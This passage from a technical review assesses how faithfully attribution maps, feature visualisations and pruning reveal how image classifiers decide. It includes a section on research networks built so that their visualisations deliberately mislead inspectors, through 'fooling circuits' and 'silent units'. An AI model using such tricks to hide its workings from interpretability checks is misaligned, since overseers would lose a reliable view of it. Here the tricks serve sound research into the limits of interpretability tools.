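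The test is harder when the user does not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on planted clues, then tested whether explanations would reveal a clue to a user who did not know about it. Heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially when the clue was a blurred background. This is understandable for heatmaps, which can mark the background but cannot show that its blur was the reason. The heatmaps also suggested reliance on a clue in networks that did not use it, so a highlighted watermark does not prove that a network relied on it.

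*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for unknown clues. It compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. This comparison can help researchers choose a method, but someone with a single suspect network usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

Researchers can also use a planted shortcut to check other tests of faithfulness. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) ran its own tests on a network with a known shortcut, to see whether the results would lead users to a method that exposes the shortcut. SG-IG-SQ, a variant of Integrated Gradients, scored better on these tests than the original.

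### What overlap with an annotation measures

For ordinary photographs and medical scans, researchers often use a region marked by people as the correct answer. The pointing game counts a hit when the most important pixel of the map lies inside that region, and the score is the share of images with a hit. RMA is the share of the map's total importance that lies inside the region. If a map's most important pixel is on a marked tumour but 90% of its importance is elsewhere, it scores a hit in the pointing game but an RMA of only 0.1.

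Both scores need a comparison with chance. If the marked region fills a fifth of the image, a uniform map gets an RMA of 0.2. Arras and colleagues point out that a fixed map pointing at the centre does well in the pointing game, since photographers tend to put the object there.

Overlap compares a map with an annotation, and neither the formula nor the annotation involves the network. The map depends on the network, but how accurately it reflects the network is still in question. In the scenes with coloured shapes, there was good reason to think that the network used the marked object, because nothing else in the image gave the answer. With a scan, whether the network used the marked region has to be measured separately.

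### The heart study

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) evaluates attribution maps for two models that watch an ultrasound video of the heart and estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim used Grad-CAM to explain R(2+1)D, a CNN for video, and Chefer relevance, which combines attention with gradients, to explain VideoMAE, a transformer.

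They divided each frame into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, kept the top 30% of each map, and measured the fraction of this area that fell inside the ventricle outlined by experts. Random maps scored 0.164 on adult hearts, so a map with 60% of its marked area inside the ventricle would reach about 3.7 times the chance level (0.6/0.164).

To find out whether the models used the ventricle, Han and Kim filled its cells with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, which destroys its structure without leaving a black hole. They did the same to an equally large control region and compared the changes in the estimate:

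u = |change after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control region|

Repeating the measurement with fresh random pixels and control regions gave a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98. The study also replaced the cells that the map marked outside the ventricle, in case the model was using something that the experts' outline left out.

| Model and patients | Overlap, as a multiple of chance | Effect of ventricle / effect of control | Neither ventricle nor marked region mattered | AUC |
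|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE (transformer), adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62% | 0.52 |
| R(2+1)D (CNN), adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13% | 0.67 |
| R(2+1)D (CNN), children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17% | 0.70 |

For adults, the models differed by 18% in overlap but by a factor of three in dependence on the ventricle. In 62% of the transformer's cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the region marked by the map notably changed the estimate. The transformer used the marked region but not the ventricle in only 3.3% of cases, so gaps in the experts' outlines explain little.

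The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well overlap identifies the videos in which the model depended on the ventricle. It is the probability that a randomly chosen video with strong dependence has higher overlap than a randomly chosen one with weak dependence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap was practically useless for the transformer (AUC 0.52) and a modest guide for the CNN (AUC 0.67).

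In Han and Kim's table, the CNN's overlap was higher for children than for adults (4.71 versus 4.20 times chance), but its dependence on the ventricle was lower (3.4 versus 6.0). This contradicts their conclusion that overlap put their settings in the right order and only understated the differences. It is also the fairest comparison in the study, because the kind of network and the explanation method stay the same.

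The result depended heavily on how many frames Han and Kim altered. Experts outline the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames, when it is fullest and when it is emptiest. When Han and Kim altered only those two, replacing the ventricle changed the estimate by 0.0173 and replacing the control region changed it by 0.0182, so the ventricle appeared not to matter. Altering all 32 frames reversed that conclusion. These figures match the transformer's results, not the CNN's, but the same problem applies to any model that can recover the information from the other 30 frames, just as it applies to covering one of two patches when either is enough.

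Several limits make the comparison between the two models less certain. They differ in architecture and explanation method, so either or both could explain the difference in overlap or AUC. The control regions also avoided the cells that the map marked, so if Grad-CAM was better at finding important cells, its control regions would matter less and the CNN's ratio would look larger. The ventricle is normally darker than the surrounding tissue, so filling it may have changed its brightness as well as its structure.

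The 3.55 is also doubtful, because the three transformers that Han and Kim trained had an average raw overlap of 0.497, which is 3.0 times the stated chance level of 0.164. The chance level may have differed between the models, but with the stated value the gap in overlap would be nearly 40% instead of 18%, still far smaller than the gap in dependence.

### Training a network for better-looking maps

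Overlap can also improve because of how a network was trained. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. One version had ordinary training. The other used an extra term that rewards consistent maps:

training loss = classification error + 0.25 × inconsistency of the maps

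If a scan is flipped, its Grad-CAM map should flip too, and should resemble the original scan's map more than the maps of other scans. The training did not use the tumour outlines. The table gives averages over five groups of patients.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| RMA | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
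| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose clearly, but scores on the three tests that alter the image moved in different directions or not at all. The changes in insertion and deletion scores were no larger than the typical variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues fairly conclude from these numbers that better localisation should not count as better faithfulness.

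It is unclear whether the extra training made the second network rely more on the tumour, in which case the shift in its maps towards the tumour would be correct, or changed only the maps. Replacing the tumour in both networks' input images, as Han and Kim did with the ventricle, would help to distinguish these cases.

The results for pituitary tumours show the risk of treating overlap with the tumour as the goal. Both networks classified more than 94% of these tumours correctly, but their maps scored below 13% on the pointing game and below 6% on RMA. Earlier research had predicted the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. If a network does the same, its faithful maps should miss the tumour, and training it to produce better-looking maps could hide its reliance on those other areas.

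### Edited photographs and their originals

Photographs edited with AI tools also provide a known answer, because the editor specifies which region to change. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used 368 sets, each containing an original photograph, an edited version and a mask of the requested edit. The detector, which estimates whether a picture is AI-generated, relies on a transformer, so the paper's ranking of explanation methods may not hold for CNNs.

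Two of the maps tested, a bright spot in the centre and the output of an edge detector, ignore the detector being explained. The last column below shows how much more the detector's score fell after blurring the regions a map ranked highest than after blurring those a random map ranked highest. The figures come from 200 edited photographs.

| Map | Pointing game | Extra fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
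| Edge detector | 0.650 | 0.015 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.176 |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.119 |
| Random | 0.075 | 0 |

The edge detector, which never used the detector being explained, scored highest in the pointing game. Its extra fall was too small to distinguish from zero, as was the centre's. Integrated Gradients usually pointed outside the edit but still highlighted regions that affected the detector. If Kuturin and colleagues had reported only the pointing game, the edge detector would have ranked as the best explanation.

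The detector also affected the comparison. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did measurably better than a random one on that version. With the later detector, 12 of 17 maps did. A ranking of maps may therefore depend as much on the detector as on the methods.

Blurring regions to test the maps favours occlusion, because this study's occlusion method also uses blurring. On the earlier detector, filling the regions with the average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the results for one family of maps, although none of those results was statistically clear.

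Paired-image replacement could avoid such arbitrary fillings. Instead of blurring a region of the edited photograph, it copies in the same region from the original:

test image = m ⊙ original + (1 − m) ⊙ edited photograph

Here m is 1 in the region to replace and 0 elsewhere. If an AI tool added a crack to a mug, the test image shows the intact mug in the same position and lighting. Goyal and others introduced this kind of swap in 2019 to generate explanations, and Eckstein and others used it in 2021 to evaluate maps. Kuturin and colleagues endorse it for keeping test images realistic, but they report results only for blur and average colour, so their study does not show how the rankings would change with this swap.

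Copying the original pixels back into the edited region is a reliable test only if the two pictures match everywhere else. For one of the three editing tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the others. With that tool, restoring only the requested region would leave much of the edit in place, and the detector might still respond to it. Most photographs also have no matching original to copy from. A generative model could paint a substitute, but Kuturin and colleagues rule that out for their own task because it would add the kind of traces that the detector is meant to find.

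## Pictures of what single units respond to

An attribution map may correctly mark a dog's head without showing whether the network used the ears, the eyes or the fur. Some researchers therefore describe the units inside the network, usually with pictures of what makes a unit respond strongly. Such a picture can show what a unit responds to, but not whether a decision depends on that unit. Suppose that unit u responds to dogs' faces, unit v responds to dogs' paws, and the logit for "dog" is 2u + 0v. A picture of paws would describe v perfectly, even though v has no effect on the "dog" logit.

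### Finding or making a strong response

The simplest method is to run the network on many photographs and display the ones that activate the unit most. If the top nine all show dogs' faces, the unit probably responds to something in dogs' faces. But eyes, noses and fur nearly always appear together, so the photographs do not show which of them are needed to activate the unit.

Feature visualisation, which Erhan and others introduced in 2009, makes an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation a, while the network's weights stay fixed:

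xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε × ∂a/∂xₜ

Olah and others, who refined the method in 2017, argued that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. For example, if a unit responds only to eyes, the image should fill with eyes.

Plain optimisation usually produces noisy pictures, so most versions maximise a(x) − λR(x), where the regulariser R penalises unnatural images, for example those with large differences between neighbouring pixels. Other versions blur, shift or rotate the image between steps. These methods make the picture easier to read, but they also change what it shows. Suppose a unit takes two pixel values between 0 and 1 and computes a = x₁ − x₂. Without a penalty, the best image is white next to black, with an activation of 1. With the penalty R = (x₁ − x₂)² and λ = 1, the best difference is ½, so the picture shows an edge with half the contrast for the same unit.

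### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and others published in 2017, uses photographs in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, software finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the feature maps to the size of the photographs, marks everything above that level, and compares the marked area with each concept's outlines over the whole dataset:

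IoU = area in both / area in either

The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU (intersection over union), if that IoU exceeds 0.04. If the marked area and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 is enough, because 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. A unit labeled "lamp" may therefore respond mostly to other things. But a much higher threshold would exclude good detectors of large objects. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even when every marked pixel is correct.

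Bau and colleagues also replaced the units of a layer with random mixtures of them, which preserved the layer's information. Far fewer mixtures than units matched a concept, which is good evidence that single units are worth describing. Still, many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) give examples of concepts in their own network that a different set of labels did not cover, such as a ship's mast and the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than the labelled parts.

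### Splitting activations into concepts

CRAFT, which Fel and others introduced in 2023, looks for concepts that are spread over several units. It takes photographs of one class, cuts them into crops and records the activations in a late layer. These form a matrix A with a row for each crop and a column for each unit. CRAFT then finds two smaller matrices without negative numbers whose product is close to A:

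A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept, described as a pattern of unit activations, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, the crops with the most of concept (2, 0, 1) might show wheels, and those with the most of concept (0, 3, 1) might show windows. A crop with activations (2, 3, 2) then contains each concept once. The third unit is active in both concepts, so the photographs that activate it most would be a confusing mixture of wheels and windows. If a concept is still too vague, CRAFT repeats the procedure in an earlier layer.

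To estimate importance, CRAFT randomly varies the amounts in U, runs the rest of the network on the result, and calculates how much of the variation in the logit is due to each concept. This tests whether the output depends on a concept, but it uses the approximation UW instead of the real activations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that the network never uses these concepts to compute its output, so their importance and location in the image are estimates. The concepts are also specific to a class, so analyses of buses and cars would produce separate "wheel" concepts.

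### Switching units off

Unit ablation tests dependence more directly. A researcher sets one feature map to zero and records the change in the logit S:

effect of unit k = S(x) − S(x with Aᵏ = 0)

A unit's effect on a class can be measured by setting the unit to zero and recording how far the class score, taken before the softmax, falls. For the last feature maps of an ordinary ResNet, the drop equals the unit's average activation times its weight for the class. For earlier layers, the researcher has to run the rest of the network. Zero is only one possible baseline, and it may be a very unusual value for a unit that is normally active. As with image patches, redundancy can also make a unit look less important than it is, because the score may barely change if other units carry the same information.

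In 2018, Morcos and others used ablation to check whether units that are easy to describe are also important. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average activation across all the other classes. A unit with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 has a selectivity of 0.6. Selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing a unit reduced overall accuracy. Units that responded clearly to one class, such as cats, were no more likely to be important for accuracy than units whose responses were hard to interpret.

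Zhou and others repeated the experiment later that year and confirmed this result for overall accuracy. But removing a single unit could greatly reduce accuracy for particular classes, and selectivity helped to predict which units mattered to a class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. The two studies measured different outputs, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Even a result for a whole class does not show which units matter to the decision about one photograph.

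### Making a unit show the Mona Lisa

Ablation does not check whether the picture of a unit is right. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the pictures are deliberately wrong. Their "fooling circuit" works because synthetic images look unlike photographs at every step of the optimisation. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Three further units compute:

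B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 7, the circuit gives:

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Synthetic image | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Unit A copies the feather unit on photographs and the doughnut unit, D, during feature visualisation. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) and shuffled all the visualisations among the units. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained the painting. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E, the unit that distinguishes photographs from visualisation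 images, occasionally misclassifies them.

Geirhos and colleagues' other method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added "silent" units whose bias is negative enough to keep them at zero for every training photograph. During visualisation, the activation rises high enough to switch on the silent unit, which then determines the picture. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units ended up with nearly the same picture. The network's accuracy did not change, and neither did any of its 10,000 predictions on a newer set of photographs. Pruning the silent units would restore the original pictures without changing any of those predictions.

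Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who knew about a particular trick could detect it, and that most developers don't want to deceive anyone. But the researchers' networks prove that a picture of what a unit responds to most strongly can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

This undermines a recent attempt to score such pictures. In *IntActEval*, Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) feed the image from each of 250 optimisation steps back into the network and treat the area under the activation curve as the picture's faithfulness. They tested five methods on seven CNNs they had trained on small photographs. Plain optimisation and a version with added noise scored best on all seven, while methods that smooth, shift or rotate the image scored worse. They conclude that the noisy pictures are more faithful and that CNNs probably use noise as a feature.

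I think the ranking mostly follows from the definition. Plain optimisation maximises what the score measures, whereas a regulariser gives up some activation, as when the two-pixel unit's activation fell from 1 to ½. A silent unit would raise the score further while making the picture wrong. The experiment also maximised the average activation of the whole last convolutional layer, so it did not test pictures of single units.

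### Different routes through an ordinary network

Nobody had tampered with the network in the next experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They reasoned that if a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate much the same units on the way to the last layer as photographs of cats do. For each layer of Inception V1, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They then rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0:

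similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

If the correlations are 0.5 for the same class, 0.3 for different classes and 0.32 between a synthetic image and photographs of its class, the similarity is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1.

For ten randomly chosen classes, the similarity between how the network processed synthetic and real images of the same class stayed close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the network processed a synthetic cat and a real cat about as differently as a pizza and a real cat. The unfamiliarity of the synthetic images does not fully explain this, because the network still processed photographs from two other collections, one of which contained no ImageNet classes, much more like one another.

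Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is fair for processing in the early and middle layers of this network, but similar activations can have different causes. The experiment also covered only units of the last layer, where the right answer is known. Passing the check would also prove little. If a unit responds to grass, a realistic picture of a cow standing on grass would pass but still be misleading.

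### What the maximum leaves out

A better optimiser could not remove every difficulty, because the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They treat a unit as a function f of an image and suppose that a user sees the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with both values. The user then has to predict f for a new image. Always guessing the midpoint guarantees an error of at most half the range:

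error ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem states that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. It remains true if the user knows that f consists of straight pieces, or that it never falls as the inputs rise. The proof uses two functions like these, here with a single input:

| x | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
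| f₂ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two units can both have a minimum activation of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations can be identical. But at x = ½, one can have an activation of 0 and the other an activation of 1. Any prediction made from the shared visualisation is then wrong by at least ½ for one of the units, and the user cannot tell whether the activation is closer to 0 or 1.

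For convex functions, the guaranteed error can shrink, but not below a quarter of the range. Even a linear function may not be determined by the pictures if it has more than one input. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Among the classes that Geirhos and colleagues studied, the pictures always determine the function only for constant functions and linear functions of one input. A known limit on how fast the activation can change also helps, if the limit is low enough.

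This theorem, like the earlier one about complete and linear attribution maps, concerns the worst case, so the units of trained CNNs need not behave like f₁ and f₂. Geirhos and colleagues say that showing several strong images instead of one would not remove the problem. Photographs that strongly activate a unit have the same limitation.

### How well people predict a unit's response

Experiments with people can show whether the pictures help with the units that training actually produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as the improvement it brings to people's predictions:

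utility = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit of Inception V1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Experts did no better than lay people, and accuracy was not significantly different for units chosen for their clear pictures.

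This result is consistent with the theorem, because the new photographs were among those with the highest and lowest activations. The task may also favour photographs, since people can match one photograph to another by general resemblance.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task in which such matching was less useful. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and were asked which copy activated the unit more. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should have a clear advantage in this task.

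| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68% |
| Photographs, or other alternatives | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images therefore improved people's accuracy by only about 8 percentage points over having no references, almost the same as photographs did. People did better than chance even without references, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. The experiment does not support the claim that images made by optimisation show the causes of a unit's response more clearly than example photographs do.

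Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, including two kinds of transformer. As in the earlier work on Inception V1, photographs helped people predict the units' responses more than synthetic images did, and this held in every network where the study compared the two. With photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and newer or larger networks were no easier to predict than Inception V1, which dates from 2014. Accuracy fell sharply when the test photographs activated the units less extremely, so the 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units' ordinary behaviour.

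### A score without people

Such experiments are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. The result is the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), also known as the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the reference images that activate a unit most and least, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new image q to a set E. The software calculates:

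Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ(α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the new image that really activates the unit, q⁻ is the one that does not, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such pairs. Suppose that q⁺ has similarities of 0.5 to E⁺ and 0.2 to E⁻, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The difference in brackets is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and with α = 6.25 the probability of a correct choice is 0.92. (The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 could never produce its reported scores of 0.99. The software probably divides by 0.16, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25.)

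The MIS predicts human accuracy on single units almost as well as noise in the human data allows, with a correlation of 0.80 against a maximum of about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the MIS to pick the easiest and hardest units in two CNNs, then tested them on 236 new participants, who found them easy and hard as predicted.

They then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks, again with photographs as the reference images. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower. When they trained a ResNet-50, its average rose to about 0.93 during the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

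A high MIS means that the images that activate a unit look alike and differ from images that do not activate it. It does not measure whether any class score depends on the unit. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored well above chance, apparently because many of its random units respond to colour.

### Building networks with more structure

Since the theorem rules out guarantees for arbitrary networks, Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with more structure, so that a user knows something about a unit before looking at its picture. As preliminary evidence, they started the optimisation from photographs for 84 units of Inception V1 and measured how sharply its direction turned at each step. People predicted a unit's responses better when the first steps were straighter (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and human accuracy). But the correlation was weaker over all 512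 steps, and another measure of straightness did not correlate with accuracy.

*FaCT* takes this approach further with a network that has to use its concepts. It is built from B-cos layers, which replace the usual bias and ReLU. For an input x and a weight vector ŵ of length 1, such a layer computes:

output = (ŵ·x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine measures how closely the input matches the weights. For any given image, the whole network acts like one weighted sum, although the weights change with the image. Partway through the network, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at each position as a combination of at most 8 to 32 concepts from a list of thousands. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one example, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The approach works for CNNs and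 transformers, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same B-cos networks without concepts.

Contributions that add up to the output need not predict the effect of removing a concept, although Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design. With B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine between ŵ and x is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it credited to the first input. Removing the second input, whose contribution is zero, changes the cosine to 1 and raises the output to 3.

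They therefore also tested the contributions by deleting concepts from most to least important. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by gradients or by the variance method that CRAFT uses. This is better evidence than their other two results that the network depends on the concepts. Their C²-score measures how consistently a concept marks similar things in different images, and 38 volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts looked, which is closer to plausibility. In one of the earlier layers, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse because the network relied on them for every class, which pictures of the concepts would not have revealed. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues protected those concepts and repeated the test, their ranking still did best.

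## Pruning as a way to find the units behind one decision

Ablating one unit shows how the output changes without it. Some researchers instead remove as many units as they can while keeping the output the same, and treat the remaining units as the explanation of that output. If a few hundred of a network's thousands of channels reproduce a decision, a person has far fewer units to examine. But the pruned network may not reach that decision in the same way as the full network.

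### Filters that a network can do without

The early form of the idea applied to a whole dataset. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning*, scored each filter by its classification accuracy reduction (CAR):

CAR(i) = accuracy of the network − accuracy without filter i

Abbasi-Asl and Yu's algorithm removes the filter with the lowest classification accuracy reduction (CAR), recalculates CAR for the remaining filters, and repeats. In the published version, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (2021), it removed 103 of the 256 filters in the second layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, while accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. Abbasi-Asl and Yu had grouped the filters by hand according to the image patches that activated them most. The algorithm tended to keep at least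 one filter from each group, so they concluded that it removes redundant filters.

But the network may still use a redundant filter. If two filters can substitute for each other, the choice of which one to prune is arbitrary, although the original network used both. The figure of 103 also depends on retraining, which let the other layers adapt. Without retraining, the algorithm could remove only 67 filters at the same accuracy.

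Of the first 20 filters pruned from the first layer, 15 responded to colour, which Abbasi-Asl and Yu take as a sign that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. In the 2017 version, however, most of the classes that did worse after pruning had distinctive colours, such as the lorikeet and the European fire salamander. A filter that hardly affects average accuracy may therefore decide whether an image is classified as a lorikeet.

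Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, addressed this by calculating the index for each class separately. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer mattered most to classes such as "steep arch bridge", and the image patches that activated it most showed smooth curves. They illustrated this agreement between classes and patches with only three filters, and the index still averages over all the photographs in a class.

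Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept only 10% of the filters in the last six convolutional layers of a VGG-16, chosen separately for each class. The reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their class but also 11% of all other images. Given 100 images from each of ten classes, a reduced network would accept about 99 images correctly and 99 wrongly. The selected filters were enough to recognise the class, but not to reject other classes as well as the full network does.

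### Pruning for a single photograph

Distillation-guided routing looks for the channels behind one prediction. Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, multiply each channel by an adjustable number λ, called a gate, and leave the network's weights unchanged. For each photograph x, they choose the gates that minimise:

L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σₖ |λₖ|, with every λₖ ≥ 0

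Here Λ is the list of all gates, f gives the class probabilities, and L is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the gated network gives the same probabilities as the original. The second term pushes the gates towards zero, and γ = 0.05 sets its strength. All gates start at 1. After 30 steps, the method keeps the set of gate values with the lowest total among the sets that preserved the predicted class.

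Pruning left an average of 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16. The predicted class stayed the same by design, but the correct class was among the top five 88.5% of the time, down from 90.0%.

The gates can rise above 1, which can hide a contribution. Suppose the score is u + v, with u = 2 and v = 1. Gates of 1.5 for u and 0 for v keep the score at 3, and the gates sum to 1.5 instead of the 2 they sum to when both are 1. The method favors the smaller sum, so it would drop v, although v supplied a third of the original score.

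Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, use pruning to draw a map of the pixels. Their method, PruneGrad, works on neurons, by which they mean single positions in the feature maps. It can therefore remove a filter's response to the sky and keep the same filter's response to a dog. The aim is to find a mask M, with a 1 for every neuron to keep and a 0 for every neuron to remove, that minimises:

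|f(x, M) − f(x)|, with a limit on the number of ones in M

Trying every mask is impossible, so PruneGrad takes two shortcuts. It treats the effects of removing neurons as if they simply added up, and it estimates each effect from the neuron's activation nᵢ and its gradient:

effect of removing neuron i ≈ |nᵢ × ∂f/∂nᵢ|

One backward pass estimates the effect of removing each neuron. PruneGrad removes the neurons with the lowest estimates, then runs a second backward pass through the pruned network to get the gradient for each pixel. These gradients form the map. Adding the neurons' separate effects can fail when one neuron can substitute for another. In max(a, b) with a = b, removing either neuron alone has no effect, so the sum wrongly predicts that removing both changes nothing.

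Khakzar and colleagues could remove about half of the neurons without changing the output. They compared levels of pruning with ROAR, which deletes the pixels a map highlights and retrains the network. Without pruning, the map is the plain gradient, and deleting its highlighted pixels reduced the retrained network's accuracy the least. Moderate pruning gave better maps, but they became worse again at 95%, probably because neurons that mattered were gone. This is evidence that moderate pruning helps the gradient highlight informative pixels. It does not show that the remaining neurons produced the original prediction, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network.

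### When pruning wakes a silent unit

A set of units can reproduce an output in a way that the original network never did. Suppose a network computes g + h, where h = ReLU(a − b). On one photograph, a = 1, b = 2 and g = 1. Now remove b and g:

| | a | b | g | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without b and g | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output is still 1, but it now comes from h, which was inactive in the original network because b suppressed it. In the pruned network, a and h seem to explain the original output, but g supplied all of it.

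In this example, g alone would be a smaller set, so a perfect search for the smallest set would find the right answer. But if three units supplied ⅓ each instead of g supplying 1, the original route would need three units and the route through a and h only two, so the smallest set would be the wrong explanation.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found such revived neurons in VGG-16. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the neurons for each. With a greedy pruning algorithm, about 69% of the selected neurons had been silent in the original network. They designed this algorithm to fail by never letting it remove a silent neuron, so the 69% shows what the pruning objective permits rather than what usually happens. For distillation-guided routing with gates that start at 1, the share was about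 8%. Random starting values led this method further from the originally active neurons.

There may also be several minimal sets. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with six parts whose output always equals its second input. One part can produce this output alone. Two other parts can produce it together, but neither can alone. Both sets are minimal because nothing can be removed from either, yet they share no parts. Choosing the smaller set makes the explanation shorter, but the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it.

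### Choosing neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead rank neurons by their estimated contribution to the original output and keep the highest-ranked ones. One version uses the same estimate as PruneGrad, |nᵢ × ∂f/∂nᵢ|. The other applies Integrated Gradients to the neurons of each layer, with zero as the baseline. Both versions assign a silent neuron a contribution of zero, so it can never enter the selected pathway. In the example, both versions select g.

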